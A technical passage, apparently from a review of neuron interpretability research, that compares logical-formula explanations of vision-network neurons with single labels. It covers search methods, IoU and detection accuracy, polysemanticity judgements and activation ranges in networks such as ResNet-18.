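Once a beam search has formed the pair "ball pit OR flower", it can exclude the dining rooms only from the whole pair. The beam's formula for unit 92 of the ResNet-18, "(highway OR bridge) AND NOT sky", follows the same pattern. "Highway" is a scene label here, so it covers the sky in the picture, and "NOT sky" removes those pixels. "Bridge" marks only the bridge itself, which should contain no sky to remove. The optimal search returned "(highway AND NOT sky) OR bridge", with the same IoU of 0.044.

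The optimal search gives a score of zero to any formula "X AND NOT Y" in which X and Y never share a pixel, because the NOT has no effect. It finds these cases using a table of which concepts overlap, which is computed once per dataset. Researchers who use beam search could check their NOT clauses against the same table.

### Running time and limits

For the ResNet-18 on Broden, the optimal search took an average of 5,768 seconds per neuron, or about 96 minutes, on one graphics card. Plain beam search took 5,929 seconds. On AlexNet and DenseNet-161, the optimal search was slightly slower. It computed bounds for about 128 million formulas per neuron but exact scores for only 47, whereas plain beam search computed 53,775 exact scores.

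Guided beam searches are much faster than the optimal search. MMESH took 102 seconds per neuron, and a beam search with the new bounds took 123. At those speeds, all 512 neurons of the layer would take about 15 to 18 hours, compared with 34 days for the optimal search. Unlike MMESH, the new bounds need no rectangles, and the search slows down less as formulas get longer. On a dataset of 847 concepts that never overlap, raising the formula length from 3 to 20 increased the time per neuron from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes with the new bounds, and from 0.62 to 27 minutes with MMESH.

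The optimal search slows down when no formula fits a neuron well, because thousands of formulas have similar low scores and the bounds are too loose to separate them. La Rosa and Gilpin see little point in finding the exact optimum for a neuron with an IoU below 0.04. They propose running a beam search on every neuron first and using the optimal search only for those that pass this cutoff.

Long formulas cause a similar problem, because the upper bound assumes the best case for every concept still to be added, and this becomes less realistic as more concepts remain. With enough of them, almost every upper bound approaches 1 and the search can rule out very little. The published comparison stops at three concepts, so nobody knows how far the length-10 formulas that Mu and Andreas analysed are from the optimum. Their beam of 10 should miss less than a beam of 5, but the search can drop the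 right formula in each additional round.

Text is harder still. In the language task that Mu and Andreas studied, an input is a pair of sentences, and every common word and part of speech in it counts as a concept, so almost every input has many labels. Exact counts for single-label inputs keep the bounds tight on images, but those counts are hardly ever available in this task.

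## How much better do formulas fit than single labels?

For the 512 neurons that Mu and Andreas examined in the ResNet-18, the best single labels have a mean IoU of 0.059, and formulas of up to ten concepts raise it by 68%, to 0.099 (p = 2 × 10^-9). Much of the gain comes from the first few concepts. Formulas longer than ten concepts add little, so Mu and Andreas used length 10 for the rest of their work on images. La Rosa and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 and got a mean of 0.05 for single labels and 0.08 for formulas of up to three concepts.

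The standard example is unit 106. Its best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, just above the usual cutoff of 0.04, so Network Dissection would count the neuron as a bullring detector. The length-10 formula joins eight labels with OR: bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court. It then excludes football fields and railings. The first three labels together have an IoU of 0.12, and the full formula has 0.17. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) also reports 0.157 for a length between three and ten, so the last concepts add only about 0.01.

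Excluding "railing" probably helps because a scene label such as "baseball stadium" covers the whole picture, including any railings in it. Adding "AND NOT football field" removes only pixels that also carry one of the eight other labels, and it raises an IoU of about 0.16 if the neuron fires on fewer than roughly one in seven of them. The formula therefore shows that the neuron seldom fires on football fields, though it may still fire on some.

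Longer formulas are also more likely to be unique to one neuron. At length 1, only 42% of the labels in use belong to a single neuron, and 15 neurons share the label "pool table". At length 3, 97% of the formulas belong to a single neuron, and at length 10 all of them do. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the neurons are much more specialised than single labels suggest. But with billions of formulas available, two neurons that do nearly the same thing will rarely get the same formula. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different formulas, although both describe bathroom fittings.

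### Length and size

A neuron's best IoU can never fall as the maximum formula length grows, so some rise was nearly certain. The tiny p-value only rules out there being no rise, so it is weak evidence that formulas are better explanations, and the size of the rise is more informative.

Part of the rise comes from matching the size of the neuron's mask. The IoU of two masks cannot exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, so a concept that covers far more or far less than the neuron mask's 0.5% of pixels cannot score well. ADE20K has 22,210 images, and 0.5% of their pixels amount to about 111 full images. An average scene label covers 38 images. Even if the neuron fired on every pixel of those 38, the IoU would be only 38/111, or 0.34. Three such labels joined with OR cover 114 images, which raises the limit to nearly 1.

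OR therefore helps most with small concepts, such as the various sports grounds of unit 106. AND NOT helps with large concepts by excluding part of them, as in "water AND NOT blue". Both operators bring the size of the formula's mask closer to that of the neuron's mask.

The right size is not enough without hits, though. Suppose a neuron fires at random on a share *m* of all pixels, and a formula covers a share *c*. The expected overlap is *mc*, so the IoU is about

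*mc* / (*m* + *c* − *mc*)

With *m* = 0.005, a formula of the same size scores only 0.0025. Larger formulas score higher, but never above 0.005, a twentieth of the mean that Mu and Andreas report.

For a neuron that fires at random, the search should thus return the largest labels it can find. La Rosa and colleagues saw this when they ran their version of the search on untrained networks and got what they call default labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey". In a trained ResNet-18, they checked 128 neurons and found no default labels for the highest range of activations. This is good evidence that the formulas reflect something the network learned, though it doesn't show that every concept in a long formula belongs there.

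### Detection accuracy and activation coverage

IoU combines two kinds of error in one number, and it helps to separate them. Let *h* be the number of hits, *L* the number of pixels the formula covers and *M* the number of pixels on which the neuron fires.

- Detection accuracy is *h*/*L*, the share of the formula's pixels on which the neuron fires.
- Activation coverage is *h*/*M*, the share of the neuron's firing that the formula covers.

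Since IoU = *h*/(*M* + *L* − *h*), turning both sides upside down gives

1/IoU = *L*/*h* + *M*/*h* − 1 = 1/(detection accuracy) + 1/(activation coverage) − 1

In the earlier example with ten firing pixels, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers 11 pixels and has 9 hits. Detection accuracy is 9/11 and activation coverage is 9/10, so 1/IoU = 11/9 + 10/9 − 1 = 12/9, and the IoU is 0.75 as before.

Because of the reciprocals, the lower of the two measures affects the IoU more. A label with a detection accuracy of 0.25 and an activation coverage of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.04. If both measures are 0.15, their sum is the same but the IoU is 0.08. A formula can therefore roughly double the IoU by balancing the two measures, without raising their sum.

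This seems to be much of what happens in practice. La Rosa and colleagues report the following means for the ResNet-18, with both measures counted in pixels:

| | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Formula of up to three concepts | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Activation coverage hardly changes and detection accuracy rises only a little, yet the IoU rises by more than half. The identity above holds for each neuron but not for averages. A neuron with exactly the average values in the first row would have an IoU of 0.08, well above the actual mean of 0.05, so many single labels must be either too narrow or too broad for their neuron. In the second row, the same calculation gives 0.09, close to the actual 0.08, so the formulas match the breadth of their neurons' firing better than single labels do.

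### The 2021 critique

Makinwa and colleagues object to judging formulas by the same score that the search maximises. Such a comparison will always favour the longer explanation, they argue, whereas research on how people use explanations recommends short and selective ones. They proposed detection accuracy as an independent measure but defined it by counting images:

detection accuracy = (images where the neuron fires on the formula's region) / (images that contain the formula's region)

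An image counts as a success if even one pixel overlaps, so the measure reflects how often the neuron responds to the formula, but not how much of the region it covers.

For four networks trained on Places365, the table compares each neuron's best single label with its best formula of up to three concepts. It gives the share of neurons for which each explanation scores higher. The two shares for detection accuracy don't add up to 100% because some neurons have the same score for both explanations.

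| Network | Neurons | Formula higher by IoU | Formula higher by detection accuracy | Single label higher by detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

Formulas almost always have a higher IoU than single labels, as they must. In three networks, single labels have the higher detection accuracy slightly more often than formulas do, but formulas do clearly better in AlexNet. When Makinwa and colleagues extended the comparison on the ResNet-18 to ten concepts, mean IoU generally rose with formula length and mean detection accuracy generally fell.

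They conclude that detection accuracy is the more objective measure, but it has a bias of its own. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" is the average of their two values, weighted by the number of images. Suppose a neuron fires in 8 of 10 images of bullrings and in 30 of 60 images of tennis courts. "Bullring" has a detection accuracy of 0.8, and "bullring OR tennis court" has 38/70, or 0.54. The single label scores higher even though more than three quarters of the images in which the neuron fires are tennis courts. Adding a concept with OR can raise the score only if the neuron fires in a larger share of the new concept's images than of the images that match the rest of the formula.

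Counting images also misses most of the improvement from AND and AND NOT. In a 100-pixel picture of an attic, for example, a neuron might fire on 20 of the ceiling's 40 pixels. Changing the label from "attic" to "ceiling AND attic" then raises detection accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 if we count pixels, but leaves it at 1 if we count images.

Counting pixels instead of images can even reverse the result. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues kept the name "detection accuracy" but counted pixels, and by that measure formulas scored higher than single labels on average, 0.18 to 0.15. They also reported the image count, which they called "sample coverage", and by that measure single labels scored higher, 0.58 to 0.53. So the 2021 result depends on counting an image as a full success no matter how little the neuron's mask and the formula overlap in it.

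### Detection accuracy as a stopping rule

The same measure can set the length of a formula, so the user doesn't have to choose a maximum. Makinwa and colleagues tried this in two ways on the ResNet-18. In one version, the search kept its beam of formulas with the highest IoU but picked the one with the highest detection accuracy at each step, stopping when that accuracy no longer improved. About 86% of the neurons (438 of 512) got a single label. Makinwa and colleagues rejected this version because its scores were less closely related to the accuracy of the network's predictions.

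The other version selects formulas by IoU as usual and uses detection accuracy only to decide when to stop. It gives 245 of the 512 neurons a single label and the other 267 a longer formula. Makinwa and colleagues inspected the 245 by hand and judged that for 179 of them, the single label already expressed the general idea behind the longer formula. The other 66 kept a single label only because longer formulas did not improve detection accuracy.

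This is a useful correction to giving every neuron ten concepts. But the rule inherits the bias against OR, and it stops at the first step that brings no improvement, even if the next step would help. Makinwa and colleagues suggest allowing a small tolerance but leave this to future work.

### Which score to trust

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng offer a more systematic way to choose between these scores. They start with a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". Detection accuracy, which they call precision, is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Activation coverage, which they call recall, is perfect for "pet" and "animal". Only the IoU is perfect for "pet" alone, at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

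*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns the example into two tests. The missing labels test randomly deletes half the labels of a neuron's correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. The paper applies the tests to 18 scores, on real neurons in eight settings and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score must drop for more than 90% of neurons in each test.

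The results for real neurons include the scores discussed so far and mean activation difference (MAD), which compares a neuron's average output on inputs with and without the concept.

| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when labels are added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% | no |
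| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 99.99% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |

Detection accuracy fails because deleting labels at random removes hits and misses in the same proportion. The 2021 image count was not among the 18 scores, but deleting half of the labelled images at random would leave its average unchanged for the same reason.

The team also tested the scores on neurons whose correct concept is known, such as a classifier's output neurons. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct pairs of neuron and concept above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. IoU got 0.81, detection accuracy 0.80 and activation coverage 0.67. Ordinary correlation did best, with 0.88, probably because it uses the full range of a neuron's activation and needs no threshold.

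These results support IoU as a measure of fit and weaken the case for replacing it with detection accuracy. But they don't address the main complaint of 2021, because the tests start with a concept known to be correct and damage it. A formula found by search could still score well only because the search picked out accidental patterns in the dataset, which is also the problem with INVERT's p-values.

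### Accidents of the dataset

The means quoted so far all come from the images that the search used. Scoring the formulas on fresh images would fix this, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also recommends it. It would also help to shuffle each neuron's activation maps among the images, rerun the search and measure the IoU it reaches. La Rosa and colleagues' experiment with untrained networks comes closest to this, but its results show which labels appear, not how much of the gain from 0.059 to 0.099 would remain.

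Rare labels are the most likely to be added by chance. At an IoU of 0.1, adding a concept with OR raises the IoU if the concept brings more than one hit for every ten misses. A scene label with only five images meets this condition if the neuron fires on half of one image and nowhere in the other four. Makinwa and colleagues kept every concept with at least five samples, and 468 of ADE20K's labels are scenes, so some will qualify by luck. Each raises the IoU only slightly, because the neuron's mask covers as much area as 111 images, but a long formula can include several.

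The first few concepts are better supported. For unit 106, adding two concepts more than doubles the IoU, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The search also has no access to the meaning of the labels, so it seems unlikely that it grouped eight kinds of sports ground by accident.

### Comparisons between methods

Results differ for INVERT, the method that works with labels for whole images. Its longer formulas improve AUC mainly when the user requires a broad description. Bykov and colleagues applied INVERT to 50 neurons in each of four image classifiers, with formulas of one to five concepts. Without any restriction, a single class usually gave the highest AUC. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images, or 0.1%. When the team required a formula to cover at least 0.2%, 0.5% or 1% of the images, the AUC fell, and longer formulas recovered part of the loss. They call this a trade-off between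 simplicity and precision.

*CoSy*, by Kopf and colleagues, does use new images. It prompts an image generator with the explanation and checks whether the neuron responds more strongly to the generated images than to a control set of ordinary photographs. The team validated the method on output neurons, where the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and a random class name had 0.44 to 0.49, about chance level.

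They then compared three methods on 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks. INVERT's average AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to choose from a list of words, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, ranged from only 0.44 to 0.65, partly because descriptions such as "white areas" are hard to turn into pictures.

The comparison shows that annotated labels can compete with methods that rely on a second opaque model. Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to one concept and left out Mu and Andreas's method, so their results don't show whether formulas beat single labels. Formulas with NOT would also be awkward to test this way, since the generator would have to draw, for example, water that isn't blue, with nothing else notable in the image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that tests with generated images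 tend to favour labels that are too specific, because the images show only part of what a neuron may respond to.

### What an IoU of 0.1 leaves unexplained

If detection accuracy and activation coverage are equal, an IoU of 0.1 means that both are 2/11, or about 18%. About 82% of the neuron's strong firing then lies outside the formula, and the neuron doesn't fire strongly on about 82% of the formula's pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) measured similar values in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, where they explained the highest activations of 512 ResNet-18 neurons with formulas of up to three human-annotated concepts. The mean IoU was 0.070, with an activation coverage of 18.3% and a detection accuracy of 13.7%.

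The coarse activation map partly explains the low IoU scores. Each of its 7 by 7 values covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If a neuron perfectly detects an object of 64 by 64 pixels, but its active region extends 16 pixels too far on every side, the IoU is 64²/96², or 0.44. Weak responses to the formula's pixels also count as misses if they fall below the threshold. But blurred edges alone would seldom lower the IoU of a perfect match for a large object to 0.1.

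Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest that this may be due to noise in the activations, errors in what the neuron detects, or concepts missing from Broden. They also ask whether a formula could one day replace its neuron inside the network. At an activation coverage of 18%, the formula would miss more than four fifths of the neuron's strongest activations.

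## What do formulas reveal about neurons that respond to several things?

The formula "(bookcase OR fire station) OR book" shows that a neuron fires on several kinds of input, but not whether these have anything in common. To find out how often they do, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of the 512 ResNet-18 neurons, along with their length-10 formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and called the other 40 (31%) polysemantic, meaning they fire for at least some unrelated concepts.

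| Judgement | Neurons | Share of the 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, labels related in meaning | 50 | 39% | kinds of tower |
| Abstraction, labels not related in meaning | 28 | 22% | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| Specialization | 10 | 8% | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | bookcases and fire stations |

An abstraction here is a visual pattern that several labelled things share. The pattern is obvious from the labels alone for towers, but only from the images for cradles, buses and fire escapes. Mu and Andreas read the neuron that responds to these three as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A specialization narrows a label with AND NOT, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for the exclusion.

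### How firm is the 31%?

With 40 polysemantic neurons out of 128, the standard error of the share is

√(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 128) = 0.041

Because the sample covers a quarter of the layer, the standard error is multiplied by √((512 − 128)/(512 − 1)), or 0.87, which brings it to about 0.036. The 95% interval is then roughly 24% to 38%, or 124 to 196 of the 512 neurons. In their appendix, Mu and Andreas list neurons 0 to 39 without selection and label at least 13 of them polysemantic, which is close to the share in the sample.

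The judging adds more uncertainty than the sampling. Mu and Andreas did the judging themselves, gave no written criteria for "unrelated" and reported no measure of agreement between judges. A stricter judge might have rejected all 28 abstractions whose labels are not related in meaning, raising the polysemantic share to 68 of 128, or 53%. A more generous judge who found a common pattern in half of the 40 judged polysemantic would have lowered the share to 16%.

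The definition is also strict, since one unrelated label among ten can make a neuron count as polysemantic. If each label had a 3% chance of entering a formula by accident, about 26% of length-10 formulas would contain at least one accidental label (1 − 0.97^10). Looking at the images would help a judge discount these labels, but Mu and Andreas don't explain how they handled them.

### Three neurons from the appendix

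| Unit | Mu and Andreas's reading | IoU, length 1 | IoU, length 3 | IoU, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | fields of plants | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 21 | bookcases and fire stations | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.116 |
| 16 | gyms, windmills and other things | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

Unit 7 is an easy case. Its best single label is "vineyard", and adding "orchard" and "corn field" more than doubles the IoU. These three labels are plainly related, and they account for nearly all the fit that any longer formula achieves. With up to ten labels allowed, the search adds only "AND NOT hedge" and a redundant second "vineyard".

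For unit 21, the search starts with "bookcase" and adds "fire station" and "book". The length-10 formula also includes video stores, garage doors, indoor libraries, videos, indoor convenience stores and exhibitors, and excludes archives. Most of these are places with shelves, while fire stations and garage doors seem to form a separate group. Mu and Andreas therefore call the neuron polysemantic. But a panelled garage door looks a little like a bookcase, since both are grids of rectangles. If the neuron detected such grids, the formula would be the same.

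Unit 16 looks coherent at length 3, where its formula lists indoor ice rinks, indoor basketball courts and martial arts gyms. The length-10 formula adds other sports venues but also windmills, indoor hangars, fire escapes and subway corridors, and the IoU rises by three quarters, so the later labels matter to the fit. Someone who saw only the shorter formula would probably have called the neuron a detector of sports halls. The share of neurons judged polysemantic therefore depends on the length of the formulas being judged.

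Some neurons in the polysemantic group may not have several clear meanings. Units 34 ("beds and shelves") and 35 ("water/other structures") reach only 0.034 and 0.039 with ten labels, below the usual cutoff of 0.04 for a single label. When a list of unrelated labels fits this poorly, it could be because Broden lacks the concepts to describe the neuron well.

### The ambiguity of OR

A formula with OR can list several unrelated features or describe one feature that the dataset has no word for. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would look the same in both cases.

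Among the first 40 neurons, length-3 formulas have a mean IoU of 0.066 for neurons that Mu and Andreas read as detecting a shared pattern behind unrelated labels and 0.068 for those they call polysemantic, so IoU doesn't separate the two cases. The mean is higher, about 0.10, for neurons whose labels are related in meaning.

Units with similar formulas can be interpreted differently. The length-10 formulas of units 3 and 17 begin with the same five labels in a different order: auditorium, indoor movie theater, theater stage, silver screen and conference center. Mu and Andreas describe unit 3 as detecting screens and count its labels as related, but they describe unit 17 as detecting flat areas and count its labels as unrelated. They must have based the distinction largely on the images, so a person still has to judge whether the labels in a formula are related.

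Whether a neuron counts as responding to one thing or several also depends on which words are available to describe it. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports, which could be two concepts or the single concept of aviation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also allows for concepts that have no natural human description but still form a coherent, reusable unit of information in the network. On this view, some neurons that look polysemantic to people may respond to a single thing in the network's computation. This is hard to test without evidence beyond the list of labels, because any list could have a hidden common feature.

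### Telling one feature from several

Adding the missing label could provide such evidence. For the rails neuron, researchers could outline vertical rails throughout the probing dataset and run the search again, which Mu and Andreas did not do. If "vertical rails" alone matched the score of the three-label formula, and the neuron also fired on garden fences and prison bars, the case that it responds to one feature would be much stronger. When Bykov and colleagues added watermarked images, their neuron's best label changed to "Chinese text", which shows that this kind of addition can work.

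However, a formula can score higher than a general label even when that label is available. For unit 32, "red" has an IoU of 0.045, while "(fire station OR bullring) OR boxing ring" has 0.058. Mu and Andreas nevertheless read the neuron as detecting red things. "Red" may score lower because it covers too many small patches that don't excite the neuron strongly. A fair test would therefore also check whether the neuron fires on large red objects that the formula leaves out, and whether it stops firing when someone recolours a fire station.

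Images that show only the suspected property would be a more direct test. Plain vertical bars on a grey background contain no cradle, bus or fire escape, so strong firing on them would support the idea that the neuron responds to rails. Weak firing would count against that idea only if the bars looked enough like real rails. Olah and colleagues used a related method for their cat-and-car neuron, and the images they generated showed no property common to cats and cars.

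Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tested neurons by swapping image patches. For each neuron in two late stages of a ResNet-50, they collected the 50 patches that excited it most. They grouped similar patches using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. For ten neurons with clearly separate groups, they then replaced the patch that excited the neuron most. Substituting a patch from the same group raised the neuron's activation, while substituting one from its other group lowered it.

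Gupta and Kumar take this to confirm that the groups are real features. But a neuron that responds equally to A and B should keep firing when B replaces A, so the drop is odd evidence for an OR. The second group may excite the neuron less, or the pasted patch may not fit its new surroundings. Their check for chance grouping is also weak, because they compare the groups with those in randomly rotated copies of the data. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the copies contain the same groups.

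### Different causes in the earlier layer

A more promising approach is to examine what makes the neuron fire. Bookcases and garage doors, for example, might excite unit 21 through the same horizontal-edge detectors in the layer below. If they instead excited it through separate sets of neurons, that would support the view that the unit detects two features.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, ran this kind of test on three ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron *k* in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that excited it most. For every image, they estimated how much each neuron *i* in the layer below contributed:

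contribution of *i* = activation of *i* × ∂(activation of *k*)/∂(activation of *i*)

The second factor is how strongly neuron *k* responds to a small change in neuron *i*. A neuron in the layer below therefore contributes strongly only if it is active and neuron *k* is sensitive to it. This gives one list of contributions per image. Dreyer and colleagues sorted these lists into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and looked at the images in each group.

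One neuron fired on both lipstick and boars, another on hairy dogs and mazes, and a third on printed letters and orcas. In each case, the two kinds of image excited the neuron through different neurons in earlier layers. Because lipstick and boars have so little in common, this is fairly strong evidence that the first neuron responds to two features.

Neuron 271 gave the opposite result. It fires on toy windmills and on dogs' ears, so a formula would have to join the two with OR. CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups because they look like different things, but the contributions from the layer below were similar for both. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, in which case the formula's two unrelated labels would describe one feature.

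The test can mislead in both directions, though. One set of neurons might excite a neuron when a dog's head faces left and another set when it faces right, but "dog head" would still be a good description of that neuron. Similar contributions aren't conclusive either, because the neurons below may themselves be polysemantic. If a lower neuron fires on both cats and cars, both can excite the next neuron through it. K-means also returns two groups whether or not the data contain a real division, so someone still has to judge how separate the groups are.

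Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to estimate how many neurons respond to clearly separate groups of images. In ResNet-50, splitting a neuron's images into two groups made a large difference for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 neurons, and they regard most of the others as responding to one feature. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 500, the share is 10% to 24%, lower than Mu and Andreas's 31%. But they also picked five neurons at random as examples, and they describe three of them as polysemantic. Five neurons are too few to show much about the layer, but the count clearly depends on how separate the two groups must be. With CLIP, the triangle detector would also have counted as responding to two things.

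### Do people agree on what is unrelated?

Later studies collected judgements of this kind from many more people. In one study from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), online participants saw the 20 image patches that most strongly activated a neuron and chose whether they had one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers kept 85 of 108 sets of answers after removing participants who did badly on an accuracy check.

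They compared the answers with a computed score. It splits a neuron's images into two groups, represents each group by the sum of its image vectors, and calculates

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sums

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Dissimilar groups have low cosine similarity and get a high score. The score's correlation with people's judgements of the number of themes was above 0.74, so the average judgement is fairly predictable, although two individual judges could disagree about many neurons.

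People also do reasonably well when they only have to compare. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), participants answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more uniform and agreed with a computed score in 79% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was lower in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which used a task closer to Mu and Andreas's distinction between related labels and shared visual patterns. Raters decided whether features of vision models reflected meaning, visual properties, both or neither. Individual raters matched the majority answer in 65% of trials, and two random halves of the raters agreed on the majority answer only 57% of the time. Other judges could easily have produced a different split from the 50 abstractions with related labels and 28 without.

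The problem remains when a program replaces the judges, because the program still needs a vocabulary and its result depends heavily on which one it uses. Part of Gupta and Kumar's index measures how clearly each group of patches matches one text description rather than another. When they repeated this measurement for 200 neurons with a different text model, the two rankings of the neurons had a correlation of only 0.21.

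It is also unclear whether 31% is typical of other networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* finds higher polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet-18, possibly because they have too few neurons for their features. Dreyer and colleagues see tentative signs of the reverse. Their ResNet-34, which also has 512 neurons in the layer they studied, shows less clear divisions than ResNet-101. Training also made a difference in the SemanticLens experiments, where a penalty on activity lowered the average polysemanticity score of a ResNet-34 from 91.5% to 67.0%, but that of a ResNet-50 only from 89.3% to 87.7%. These scores aren't shares of neurons, so they aren't comparable with the 31%.

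### Does every neuron have its own formula?

Mu and Andreas take the uniqueness of long formulas as a sign that neurons specialize, and a comparison with random choice can test this. If each neuron were given one of the 1,105 labels at random, about 410 different labels would come up, and 79% of them would each belong to only one neuron. The actual share is 42%. Each label in use belongs to 2.61 neurons on average, so the 512 neurons share about 196 labels. Some labels belong to many more neurons than average, such as "house" with 12.

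There are about 12 billion possible formulas of length 3 and 130,816 pairs of neurons. If formulas were assigned to neurons at random, we would expect about 0.00001 matching pairs, and practically every formula would be unique. The actual share is slightly lower, at 97%. Since chance alone would produce high uniqueness, the few matches are the informative part. For example, four neurons share "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", which suggests that they do much the same thing.

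However, neurons can have different formulas without differing much. Suppose the 15 neurons with the single label "pool table" all respond to the same 20 other things, and small differences in their activations determine which of these the search adds with OR. If the search adds two, there are 190 possible combinations. The 15 neurons form 105 pairs, so the expected number of matches is about 0.55. If the search adds nine, there are 167,960 combinations, and the expected number falls to 0.0006. All 15 formulas would almost certainly count as unique, although the neurons respond to the same 21 things.

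Units 3 and 17 show this effect. At length 5, only one formula in the layer belongs to more than one neuron, and its five labels are the same ones that begin the length-10 formulas for these two units. By length 10, the search has added different labels and exclusions to each, so both formulas count as unique.

Other vision networks also have several neurons for one concept. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports a many-to-many relation between concepts and conditions on single neurons in both a ResNet and a vision transformer. The SemanticLens researchers found over a hundred neurons related to dogs in a ResNet-50. They warn that neurons with similar meanings may still serve different purposes. For example, one could respond to a zebra's stripes and another to a striped fish's, so that a classifier can tell the two animals apart.

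Comparing the neurons' masks would test specialization better than comparing their formulas. If two "pool table" neurons fire on mostly the same pixels, they are redundant at the activation threshold used, even if the search gives them different formulas. One could also score each neuron's formula on the other neurons' masks. If unit 3's formula fitted unit 17 almost as well as unit 17's own formula did, the differences between the two formulas would be weak evidence of specialization.

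## What does a formula leave out?

The standard search fits a formula to the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations and treats weaker activations as if the neuron were off. The formula can include only concepts labelled in the probing dataset. Later work has tried to address both limitations.

### How much do weaker activations matter?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the images that excite it most. They switched off each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the effect on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For one image, the neuron's impact is

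impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Loss measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the right answer. The changes in accuracy and loss are the differences between the intact network and the network without the neuron, each as a share of the total accuracy or loss over all images. Oikarinen and Weng ranked the images by the neuron's average activation and added up the absolute values of the impacts, starting with the highest-ranked image.

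| Images included, strongest activation first | Share of total impact, all layers | Share of total impact, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about eight times the impact of an average image, but these images are so rare that they account for very little of the total impact. An explanation based only on them therefore misses most of what the neuron contributes. However, the total counts images where the neuron does harm the same way as images where it helps.

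The result applies less directly to formulas, because their threshold keeps 0.5% of positions rather than 0.5% of images. A 7 by 7 map has 49 positions, so the top 0.5% of positions could come from up to a quarter of the images. Even so, the top 10% of images account for well under half of the impact.

### One formula for each range of activation

Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method that La Rosa and colleagues published in 2023, gives each neuron five formulas instead of one. It works as follows:

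1. Collect all the neuron's non-zero activations over the probing dataset.
2. Sort them into five groups with K-means. The algorithm starts with five central values, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each central value to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
3. Take the smallest and largest activation in each group as the limits of a range. Range 1 has the weakest activations and range 5 the strongest.
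4. For each range, mark the pixels where the activation lies within the limits, and search for the formula with the highest IoU.

The mask for range 3 leaves out both stronger and weaker firing. The search uses the MMESH bounds, and the formulas contain up to three concepts.

La Rosa and colleagues chose K-means over fixed percentiles for splitting activations into ranges because fixed percentiles are more likely to divide a single concept between ranges. For example, suppose a neuron fires on all 300 pixels of dogs in a dataset and nowhere else, with 100 pixels each at weak, medium and strong activation. The label "dog" has an IoU of 1 for the neuron as a whole, but only 100/300, or 0.33, in each of the three ranges. K-means reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because it groups activations by size, regardless of what the pixels show.

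The number of ranges is also a compromise. With more than five, fewer than about 30% of the labels the search returned were new, and the rest repeated labels from other ranges.

### Default formulas

For the ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the lowest range has the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. For each range, the table shows the mean IoU over the layer and the share of 128 neurons whose formula is one of the defaults seen in untrained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

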